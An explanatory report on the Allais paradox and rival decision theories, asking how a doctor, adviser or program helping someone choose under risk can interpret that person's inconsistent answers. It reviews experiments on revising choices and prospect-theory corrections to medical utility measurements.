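# Which alternatives to expected utility help a person get what they want

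## The Allais paradox and the question of what its rival theories are for

The Allais paradox is a pair of choice problems that many people answer in a way expected utility theory rules out. That theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Roughly, the person puts a number on how much they want each outcome, uses the probabilities to average those numbers for each option, and takes the option with the highest average. The French economist Maurice Allais came up with the problems in 1952 and published them in 1953. Economists and psychologists later built rival theories that can accommodate the answers, including prospect theory, rank-dependent utility, weighted utility and regret theory.

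Most of that work aimed to describe how people choose. But doctors, financial advisers and now computer programs sometimes have to choose for other people or advise them. In this report, "the helper" is whoever does this, and "the person" is the one whose wishes are at stake. Are any of the rival theories useful to a helper trying to get the person what he or she wants?

*[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, starts from a question that the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked in a comment: "how do you 'help' someone without a utility function?" The thought behind it is that to help people get what they want, you have to treat them as wanting some things more than others, and a utility function records how much more. If Allais's problems prove that a person has no such function, the helper seems to have nothing to aim at.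 Whether that follows depends on exactly what the problems prove, which takes a little algebra to see.

### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without carrying it has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

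Now change the three numbers to 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, and the advice flips. So a helper who knows only the order in which the person ranks the outcomes does not yet know what to recommend. The helper also needs the relative sizes of the gaps between them. (The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

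John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one can derive a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles, provided those preferences meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), gives the usual four. The person can compare any two gambles. Their preferences do not run in circles. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth condition, which the Allais paradox challenges, is the independence axiom: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two the person prefers. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

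A coin toss shows why independence is appealing. On heads you get whichever of two gambles you picked, and on tails you get the same consolation gamble either way. Since your pick makes no difference on tails, the consolation gamble seems irrelevant to which one you should pick.

Leonard Savage, the American statistician who extended the theory to cases without stated probabilities, relied on a close relative of the independence axiom called the sure-thing principle, which requires that the choice between two options not depend on events in which they pay the same. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, though people at the time treated them as if they were. Allais did too, and directed his paradox at Savage's principle when, on Mongin's reading, he should have directed it at independence.

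### Allais's two problems

Allais stated the prizes in francs, 100 million and 500 million. Later writers mostly use dollars. In the first problem the person chooses between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

In the second problem the choice is between

- C: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
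- D: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

In the Allais choices, most people prefer A to B and D to C. Each preference looks sensible by itself. A guarantees a million, and D offers a prize five times as large as C's, with a chance of winning only one percentage point lower.

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the person maximizes expected utility, preferring A to B means that

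u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(1) from both sides:

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(0) from both sides:

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

That is the earlier inequality turned round, so no values of u(0), u(1) and u(5) can satisfy both.

A more cautious utility function cannot explain choosing both A and D. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, choosing A requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 10/11, while choosing D requires it to be less than 10/11. Someone for whom the first million matters more than forty times as much as each of the next four will choose A, but will also choose C. Expected utility allows the safe choice in both problems or the risky choice in both, but not the safe choice in the first and the risky choice in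 the second.

Laying the options out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets makes the conflict with the sure-thing principle visible.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each problem, both options pay the same in the last column, so by Savage's principle that column should not affect the choice. In the other columns, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so the principle implies that anyone who takes A should also take C.

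To show that independence itself is at fault, Mongin adds a lottery that pays the large prize with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Options B and D each give an 11 percent chance of playing this lottery. The remaining 89 percent chance is of $1 million in B and of nothing in D. Both problems then come down to whether the person would rather have the $1 million or the extra lottery, and independence requires the same answer in both.

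The argument depends on some assumptions that are important to a helper. One is that the person treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same final chances. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries, and someone who rejects it can make the Allais choices without giving up independence. Another is that people's choices match their preferences. Decision theorists ordinarily assume this, as Allais and his opponents both did, but a helper can't, because the person may have misread the odds or may want to take back a choice after thinking it over, as Savage did with one of his own.

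The algebra shows that no utility function of the money won fits the Allais choices. It does not rule out a function of more detailed outcomes, which could rank "nothing, after turning down a certain million" below plain "nothing". Several philosophers defend expected utility this way, but taken far enough, the defence makes the theory empty. Any behaviour at all fits a function that gives 1 to whatever the person did at that moment and 0 to everything else. Such a function is no use to someone trying to help, because it implies nothing about choices the person has not yet made.

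### What the rivals keep

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. In the theory, people also treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, so the 1 percent chance of nothing in option B can count for far more than 1 percent.

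In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank, from worst to best, among the option's outcomes. A cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and may turn down B because of its one bad ticket but still prefer D to C, both of which will probably pay nothing.

Weighted utility, which Chew Soo Hong developed in the same period, multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight specific to that outcome before averaging. If winning nothing has a greater weight than either prize, the Allais choices can fit the theory.

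In regret theory, the value of an outcome also depends on what the rejected option would have given. So getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million than after turning down a gamble that would probably have lost too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function, and a rule that combines them by valuing each option at its expected utility. Most of the four theories above keep a utility function over outcomes and drop only the rule. Regret theory is an exception, because it assigns value to an outcome together with the one the person missed. Other challenges question the utility function itself. For example, someone torn between a career in the army and one in the priesthood might still be torn if the army paid slightly more. No single utility function can represent that person's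 preferences, because it would have to rank the two careers equally at first, and the higher pay would then break the tie.

So Yudkowsky's question has less force against the Allais choices than it first seems to. A person whose choices fit rank-dependent utility does have a utility function, but doesn't maximize its average.

An example in the encyclopedia entry shows why a helper should care about the difference. One coffee drinker cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but hates to risk a guaranteed cup. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. A helper who uses expected utility to interpret that preference must conclude that the second cup is worth less than the first to both of them. That is true only of the first drinker, so the helper will give the other bad advice when a second cup is available without risk.

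This works only if there is a fact about how much each drinker values the second cup, beyond what they choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether there is. Realists such as Allais hold that a utility function measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, which people may know partly by introspection. Others hold that preferences define the utility function, so there is nothing further to get right. On their view, if two models account for the same choices with different utilities, a helper cannot ask which utilities are the true ones. According to the LessWrong post, a person's utility function should not model their current behaviour, since that would imply they were already perfectly rational, and one has to look past behaviour to what the person really wants. This advice is attractive, but a helper who follows it needs some account of how behaviour goes wrong.

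### Three jobs for a model

"Useful to a helper" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A helper can use a model as the criterion, the formula for ranking a person's options. If the criterion is rank-dependent utility, the person's extra concern for bad outcomes directly affects the recommendation, so a client who dreads the worst case may get a different portfolio from the one with the highest expected utility.

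A helper can also use a model to correct a measurement of what the person values. Suppose a person finds $400 for certain as good as an even chance of $1,000. Under expected utility, $400 is worth half as much to them as $1,000. But if they treat a 50 percent chance as though it were 42 percent, the right figure is 0.42 rather than 0.5, and the helper has mistaken an attitude to chance for an attitude to money. Such errors can be very large. The encyclopedia entry cites a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If they maximize expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. A helper who assumed that a person refused the small bet because of how they value money, and built a utility function on that assumption, would turn down extremely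 good offers on the person's behalf.

Finally, a model can forecast what the person will do. Helpers need forecasts even when they don't want to imitate the behaviour they predict. A doctor who recommends a treatment wants to know whether the patient will stick with it, and an adviser wants to know whether the client will sell everything after a bad month.

The field's usual terms only partly match these jobs. *Decision Theory FAQ*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes theories of what an ideal agent would choose (normative), how people actually choose (descriptive), and how real people can choose better by the standard of the normative model (prescriptive). Forecasting calls for a descriptive model, and a criterion is prescriptive. Correcting a measurement involves both, because the helper uses a descriptive model of how people answer questions about risk to find the values that a prescriptive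 model then works with.

A model may fail at one of these jobs and succeed at another. Expected utility makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory notes that this does not settle whether people should follow it. Prospect theory might predict choices well but be a poor guide to making them. A helper could use it to interpret the person's answers and predict whether they will stick with the advice, but still rank the options by expected utility, reasoning that a 1 percent chance should be weighted as 1 percent however large it feels.

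A formula alone doesn't determine whether it should be used to describe choice or to guide it. Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory as a description of choice. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a close relative of Quiggin's model as an account of how a rational person may choose. The paradox has also been used in both ways. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as a normative argument, about the "rational man" and not the "real man", and that decision theorists generally began only in the late 1970s to treat it as evidence that expected utility fails to describe behaviour. The later reading is enough for a forecast, for which it matters only that people do choose A and D. A helper looking for a criterion has to address Allais's claim that a prudent person can be right to choose A and D.

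## Deciding whether a person's Allais choices are mistakes

A helper can simply carry out a choice the person has already made. But when the person wants advice about a choice they have not made yet, such as how to invest for retirement, the helper has to work from their earlier answers. Suppose those answers include the Allais choices. If the person made one of them by mistake, the helper should find out which one, discard it and keep using expected utility. If the person meant both, a helper who keeps using expected utility will sometimes recommend things the person does not want.

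Leonard Savage decided that his own Allais choices contained a mistake. Allais put the problems to him over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage chose A and D, as most people do. Later he laid the options out as numbered tickets and considered only tickets 1 to 11. Given one of those tickets, he preferred the smaller prize outright to ten chances in eleven of the larger one. That meant taking A and C, so he gave up D. Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in "a different, more subtle sense". He seems to have meant that a preference can be wrong if it conflicts with a principle the person still accepts after thinking it over, as his preference for D did.

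Decision analysts, who advise clients by working out the expected utility of their options, generally took Savage's side. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who gave decision analysis its name, defended it in his 1992 essay "In Praise of the Old Time Religion". In his view, clients seek help because their unaided judgment goes wrong, so evidence that unaided people break the rules is no reason to change them. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who edited the volume containing the essay, reported putting two questions to a vote at the conference that led to the book. Everyone agreed that maximizing expected utility was the right rule for decisions under risk and that people do not follow it unaided. The vote suggests that those specialists considered the matter settled, but a helper works for a client, who may disagree with them.

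The analysts argued that breaking the axioms can lead a person into a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. They also predicted that people who learn that their choices break the axioms will side with the axioms and reject the choices, a claim made by Savage and several later defenders of expected utility (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*).

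Allais did not think these choices were mistakes. He held that a prudent person judges a gamble as a whole, not ticket by ticket, and that security has a value of its own when it is close to complete. In the first problem, tickets 12 to 100 help make A a guarantee, which a person gives up by taking B. The second problem offers no guarantee. So Allais could accept everything in Savage's table and still choose A and D.

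*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) follows the economist Itzhak Gilboa's suggestion to explain to people which axiom they have broken and see whether they want to change their choices. If they do, their original choices were irrational by their own standards; otherwise, the choices were rational for them, even if an economist disagrees. The answer can differ from person to person, which suits a helper who needs to know about one client rather than people in general. But experimenters who have tried this, some of them long before Gilboa, have had very different results depending on how they asked.

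### Giving people the arguments

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a pair of Allais problems and then showed each of them an argument against their choices. People who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's argument against it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. But the money was imaginary, and 29 people are too few to settle much.

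Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people, each of whom received the outcome of one of their choices, picked at random. At first, 87 respected the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 to make their choices consistent, and Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 to switch to the Allais choices. Afterwards, 61 people broke the principle, compared with 60 at the start.

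What changed was how they broke it. In the first round, the violations were divided fairly evenly between the Allais choices and the reverse pattern, B and C, which nobody has tried to defend. In the second round, 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 the reverse. A likely explanation is that many of the first answers were slips, which can go in either direction, and that people corrected the slips that had no argument behind them. (It also matters that participants could read a case for the Allais choices but none for the reverse.)

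After reading Savage's argument, 17 of the people who had initially made the Allais choices made them again, and 16 switched to a consistent pair of choices. So a helper who knows only that a client has made the Allais choices can't tell whether the client would stand by them.

Some participants may have switched out of politeness, since each read only the argument against their own choices. The researchers reply that mere obedience should have made the same share of both groups switch, whereas 53 percent of those who read Savage's argument did and 36 percent of those who read Allais's. This reply is weak because Savage's readers included the people with the reverse pattern, who had little reason to keep their choices. A related experiment at the same university provides better evidence. Some of its participants saw both arguments whatever they had chosen, and the researchers found no difference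 between their rate of switching and that of the other participants.

### Letting people choose the rules first

An authority's argument about one particular problem might sway people without revealing much about their principles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) therefore asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and only then showed them gambles.

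For each rule, participants could either let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. If someone adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. There were six rules, including independence, and each had a deliberately unappealing opposite. The opposite of transitivity would give the person C instead of A. These "control axioms" let the experimenters check whether people were adopting any rule they were shown.

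On average, about 85 percent of participants adopted each real axiom, and about 10 percent adopted its opposite. Participants then chose between gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had adopted an axiom were no less likely to break it than those who hadn't. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

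Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the gambles they had picked. Participants could drop the rule, change the gambles, do both, or do neither. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way. A few ended in some other way, for example with new gambles that still broke the rule. The online rows come from a follow-up with 500 people that focused on independence.

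| Rule in conflict with the gambles | Conflicts | Left as they were | Rule dropped | Gambles changed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |
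| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |

The top row favours Savage, because participants who resolved a conflict usually kept the axiom and treated their choices as the mistake. But that row averages over six axioms, and the result for independence is much weaker than the average. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and they did so just as often to fit its opposite, a deliberately silly rule. So the 31 percent could consist largely of people who go along with whatever rule is on the screen.

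Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time. They also corrected the statistics so that people who had broken many rules did not count for more than people who had broken few. They found that participants were clearly more willing to correct their gambles to fit the real axiom than to fit its opposite in only two cases: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second is different from the independence axiom. It requires that someone who picks one gamble out of three still picks it when one of the others is removed. In a new online experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for this second axiom, though the effect was smaller. People corrected 21 percent of their violations of it, against 7 percent for its opposite.

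The last row of the table, branch independence, comes closest to Allais's own problems. Much like the sure-thing principle, it requires that a person's preference between two gambles stay the same when the part they have in common is swapped for another. Allais's second problem differs from his first only by such a swap. In 22 conflicts over this axiom, participants changed their gambles 12 times and never dropped the axiom. This seems to support Savage, but the comparison with the opposite rule rests on only eight conflicts, and whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the method used.

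The online data do not support the idea, also suggested by Savage's story, that people who think harder should be more likely to accept the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Among people with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their gambles to fit independence and 17 percent dropped the axiom. Among people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. Those who dropped the axiom also took longer before their first click (41 seconds, against 28 for those who changed their gambles). These are only correlations, and a slow answer can be a sign of confusion. Still, a helper should not assume that a client who changes their gambles to fit the axiom has understood it better than one who doesn't.

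### Why a similar experiment came out the other way

Herweg and colleagues ran a modified version of this experiment in Bonn and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four axioms: transitivity, branch independence, first-order stochastic dominance (never choose a gamble over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some) and consistency (treat two gambles with the same prizes and chances alike). They left out the independence axiom because they wanted to avoid gambles built out of other gambles. Their results are still relevant to the Allais choices because branch independence covers the change from Allais's first problem to his second.

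A violation counted as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing gambles that fit it, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Some violations fit neither description, for instance when the participant endorsed the axiom but kept breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70 percent were intentional. For branch independence, about 91 percent were.

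These two similar experiments may disagree so much partly because they gave different people the chance to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted participants only with violations of rules they had adopted, so their count left out anyone who disliked an axiom from the start and then broke it. Herweg and colleagues let everyone reconsider every choice. When they removed the people who had not endorsed the axiom at the start, the share of intentional violations of branch independence fell from 91 percent to 62.5 percent, and too few people remained to rule out an even split.

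Leaving out the objectors biases the result towards the axioms. But the fuller count may include participants who "rejected" an axiom only because they preferred to make their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to have the rule applied for them. Others may not have understood the explanation. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tired participants were just leaving everything unchanged, and found that in about 29 percent of the intentional violations the participant had changed their mind about the axiom during the revision stage. Some of the participants in the other 71 percent may have had no firm view.

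The control axioms may account for another part of the difference between Ohio, where 82 percent of participants adopted branch independence, and Bonn, where only 40 percent did. Herweg and colleagues suspect that a sensible rule looks better among nonsensical ones, so they left control axioms out of the Bonn experiment. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Their suspicion is plausible, but the controls in Ohio showed how readily people will change their gambles to fit a bad rule, and the Bonn experiment could not detect this without them.

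Most of the Bonn participants saw what each number on a 100-sided die would pay under each gamble, so they could compare the two outcomes for any given number. This makes it easy to see when one might regret a choice, which gives some people a reason to break an axiom. Another 112 participants saw only a list of prizes and chances, as in Ohio. With the detailed display, 52 percent of people violated dominance at least once, while nobody did with the plain list. Yet the share of intentional violations of branch independence hardly changed, at about 87 percent with the plain list. The way a helper lays out the options can evidently produce or prevent violations, but it doesn't explain why the people in Bonn stood by theirs.

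### Noise and complexity

A person's Allais choices could be a mistake that they would correct or a preference that they would defend, but many people who make these choices may have no settled preference of that kind. The first round in Osnabrück is some evidence for this, because about as many people made the reverse choices as made the Allais choices.

Christina McGranaghan and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 2024, using another problem that goes back to Allais. Someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000 should, by the independence axiom, also prefer a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Many people switch to the larger prize. But this pattern could appear even if everyone prefers the safer option both times and sometimes chooses by mistake. The options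 in the second pair are closer in value, so mistakes are more common there and more people pick the larger prize by accident. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked 900 people to state amounts that would make the options equally good, and compared each person's answers for the two pairs. They found no systematic preference of the kind that the simple choices had seemed to show.

Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that similar patterns come from the difficulty of the calculation. He asked people to value gambles, described as sets of boxes containing money, that paid the contents of one box drawn at random. He also asked them to value a riskless version that paid the average of all the boxes for certain. People misjudged the riskless version in much the same way as the gambles, and those errors could not be attitudes to risk. In a published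 comment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues objected that many participants had misunderstood the riskless version, and that the resemblance was much weaker among people who had passed the comprehension checks. Oprea's participants valued single gambles, so his experiment bears on the Allais choices only indirectly.

Bayle and colleagues use complexity to explain why people corrected some violations and not others. Transitivity involves only simple gambles, whereas independence, branch independence and dominance, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures of gambles. People may fail to see that they have broken one of these three axioms even when shown the conflict. Complexity does not explain the result for consistency, however, since it is arguably the simplest of the six axioms and people did not reliably correct violations of it either.

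But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that violations of independence reflect a "normative rejection" of the axiom. A helper should stop using the axiom for a client who rejects it, but explain it better to a client who hasn't understood it. The data that Bayle and colleagues reanalysed don't show which explanation applies, because a person who leaves a conflict unresolved looks the same in either case.

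### Taking independence in small steps

One way to separate them is to make the axiom so simple that hardly anyone could misunderstand it. Benjamin and colleagues did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They broke independence into six steps, each with two questions that differed in only one respect, such as whether a gamble appeared as two stages or as a single stage with the same final chances.

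When a student answered the two questions differently, the researchers showed both answers on screen and asked whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices". The student could then change either answer, both or neither. As a check, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed those only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for pairs that conflicted, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider them.

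Of the students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Their conflicting answers fell from 22.4 percent of the possible cases at the start to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent of the possible cases to 5.3 percent. For most students and nearly all the steps, Savage's supporters were right that people wanted to remove the conflict once they saw it clearly.

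The one exception was a pair of questions where repeated chances to reconsider did not reduce the number of conflicts. Students chose between two investments, first shown alone and then shown with the earlier branches of the decision greyed out, as things that could have happened but had not. According to expected utility, the greyed-out branches should make no difference, but they did for some students. The Allais choices raise a similar issue, because a person who minds having turned down a certain million might go on minding no matter how carefully someone explains the axiom.

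The experiment is limited because the students were not choosing with real money, none of the questions was Allais's own, and nobody gave them reasons to keep their answers different. Still, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random error in the students' choices fell by 70 percent over the two sessions, with no sign that the students became systematically more or less cautious. A helper who lets a person revise their answers can therefore hope to measure the same attitudes more precisely.

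### A procedure for the helper

These experiments suggest how to ask a particular person about their Allais choices, but they don't justify a general rule for or against those choices.

1. Ask both questions without comment, at stakes the person can imagine, and check that they have understood the chances. Someone who thinks that 1 percent means "quite likely" needs an explanation of the odds before any talk of axioms.
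2. Put the two answers side by side and lay the options out as numbered tickets. Say that the answers differ, but don't call them wrong.
3. Give both arguments, at the same length and in random order. Savage's might run: "Your choice matters only if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and on those tickets A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D." Allais's might run: "In the first problem you can have a guarantee, and B gives it up. In the second there is no guarantee to lose."
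4. Let the person change either answer, both or neither, and ask why. Benjamin and colleagues offered reasons that a helper could reuse, including that the first choice was a mistake, that the options are equally good, that the person is confused, and that they chose what they thought the experimenters wanted.
5. Include some pairs of answers that already agree, keep the session short, and come back to the matter some weeks later. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to work through, participants left 33 percent of the first ones unresolved and 65 percent of the last ones.

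The revised answers are worth trusting because the person gives them with more information and after more thought. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that second thoughts are not always better. For example, someone who has planned to save may change their mind when the money is within reach. Revision is most trustworthy when the person is calm and the choice is still some way off. The helper should also keep a record of the first answers, because Allais's argument created as many new violations in Osnabrück as Savage's removed.

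If the person changes one answer and says the original was a mistake, the helper can rank their options by expected utility. Someone who ends up with A and C puts a higher value on the first million, relative to five million, than someone who ends up with B and D. Those two people should get different advice about many other gambles, so the helper should let the person decide which answer to change. Savage moved to A and C because of his own taste, but B and D would also have satisfied the axiom.

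If the person understands the conflict, keeps both answers and gives a reason, the helper should honour those answers and stop using plain expected utility where the reason applies. The helper can also use the reason to choose a replacement. A person who wants to protect a guarantee is giving extra weight to the worst outcome, as in rank-dependent utility, while a person who would hate to have turned down a guaranteed million is thinking about regret. Neither reason justifies treating every small chance as if it were large. A wish to keep a guaranteed million is little evidence of whether the person would pay extra to insure a phone.

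Some people will say that the options are about equally good. Their answers aren't evidence against expected utility, because someone who is indifferent can pick either option without violating any axiom. The helper can therefore keep using expected utility.

The most common result may be none of these. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 47 percent of the conflicts over independence ended with the participant still endorsing the axiom and still choosing gambles that violated it. A helper who gets this response, or who learns that the person changed an answer to please them, does not yet know what the person wants. The helper can try again with smaller steps. If there is no time for that, the helper can check whether the conflict affects the decision at hand, because one option may be best whether or not the person cares about guarantees. If it does affect the decision, the helper should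 explain what each option offers and let the person choose.

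## Using prospect theory to correct what people say about risk

Even a person who wants advice based on expected utility may depart from expected utility when answering questions about gambles. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) therefore proposes using prospect theory to interpret the answers and expected utility to rank the options.

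### Prospect theory for a gamble with two outcomes

In prospect theory, a person first frames a choice, which includes settling on a reference point, and then values each option as framed. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave formulas for valuing the options but acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing. A helper who wants to use the formulas therefore has to find the reference point another way.

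Take a gamble that gives a good outcome x with probability p and otherwise a bad outcome y. If x is better than the reference point r and y is worse, the value of the gamble is

u(r) + w+(p) × [u(x) − u(r)] − λ × w−(1 − p) × [u(r) − u(y)].

The first bracket is the size of the gain and the second is the size of the loss. The number λ measures loss aversion, and the functions w+ and w− turn the probabilities of gains and losses into weights. If λ is 1 and every weight equals its probability, the formula reduces to expected utility. This version comes from *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007), which keeps loss aversion separate from the utility function so that u can be the same function that expected utility uses.

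If both outcomes are gains, λ does not apply, and the value is w+(p) × u(x) + [1 − w+(p)] × u(y). If both are losses, the weights come from w− and λ multiplies the whole value, so λ does not affect a choice between options that contain only losses.

For the weights, Tversky and Kahneman proposed

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 would mean no distortion. Their median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, with a loss aversion of 2.25, though individuals vary widely. With these figures, a person treats a 1 percent chance of a gain as about 5.5 percent and a 90 percent chance as 71 percent. The switch from overweighting to underweighting comes somewhere between 30 and 40 percent.

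Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by saying that people are most sensitive to changes in probability near certainty and near impossibility. Raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 affects them more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. Professionals who want to correct these distortions in others may well share them. In a version of Allais's problems that used the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, 53 percent of 156 money managers broke the independence axiom by taking a sure $25,000 in one problem and the riskier bet in the other.

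### Two questions that should give the same answer

The standard way to measure how bad an illness is for a patient is the probability-equivalence question, which health researchers call the standard gamble. The patient chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The helper varies p until the patient finds the two equally good. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, expected utility implies that the utility of living with the illness is that value of p.

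A certainty-equivalence question keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome. For example, the helper might ask how many years with the illness would be as good as a gamble with a 0.68 chance of 24 healthy years and a 0.32 chance of death. If the patient followed expected utility, both questions would give the same utility for the illness.

Different ways of measuring a person's utilities often give different results. Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that probability-equivalence questions gave systematically higher utilities than certainty-equivalence questions. In a 2005 study, the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure, a difference easily large enough to change a doctor's recommendation.

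Prospect theory can explain the gap if the two questions give people different reference points. In the probability-equivalence question, the sure outcome stays the same while the probability changes, so patients tend to measure from the sure outcome. Death then counts as a loss, and they demand a high chance of full health before they will risk dying. In the certainty-equivalence question, the sure outcome changes, and people seem to measure from death instead. Every other outcome is then a gain, so loss aversion has no effect.

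### The correction

Let u be the utility of living with the illness, and suppose that the patient takes this as the reference point. The sure option is then neither a gain nor a loss. The gamble offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u with probability 1 − p. If the patient finds the two options equally good, the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

w+(p) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w−(1 − p) × u.

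Solving for u gives

u = w+(p) / [w+(p) + 2.25 × w−(1 − p)].

For a certainty-equivalence question measured from death, the correction is simpler. The sure outcome has a utility of w+(p), with no adjustment for losses.

Suppose a patient says that living with an illness is as good as a 0.90 chance of full health, with death otherwise. Expected utility gives the illness a utility of 0.90. With the 1992 figures, w+(0.90) is about 0.71 and w−(0.10) is about 0.17, so the corrected utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.38), or about 0.65. Here is the correction for other answers:

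| Chance of full health the patient asks for | Corrected utility of the illness |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

Now suppose a surgeon offers an operation with a 0.80 chance of full health and a 0.20 chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.80. A helper who used the uncorrected utility of 0.90 would advise against the operation, but one who used the corrected utility would recommend it. Correcting only for probability weighting would give a utility of 0.81, and correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.80, so either correction alone would leave the decision close to a tie.

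The patient has just said they would want a 0.90 chance before taking this gamble, yet the helper is recommending it at 0.80. If the patient would stand by the 0.90 after thinking about it, the helper is overruling them. The correction is justified only if loss aversion and probability weighting led the patient to an answer they would not want to act on. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed using the corrected utilities only when the helper can't hold an interactive session to sort out the biases with the person. A doctor who can talk to the patient should explain why the first answer may have been too high and ask again.

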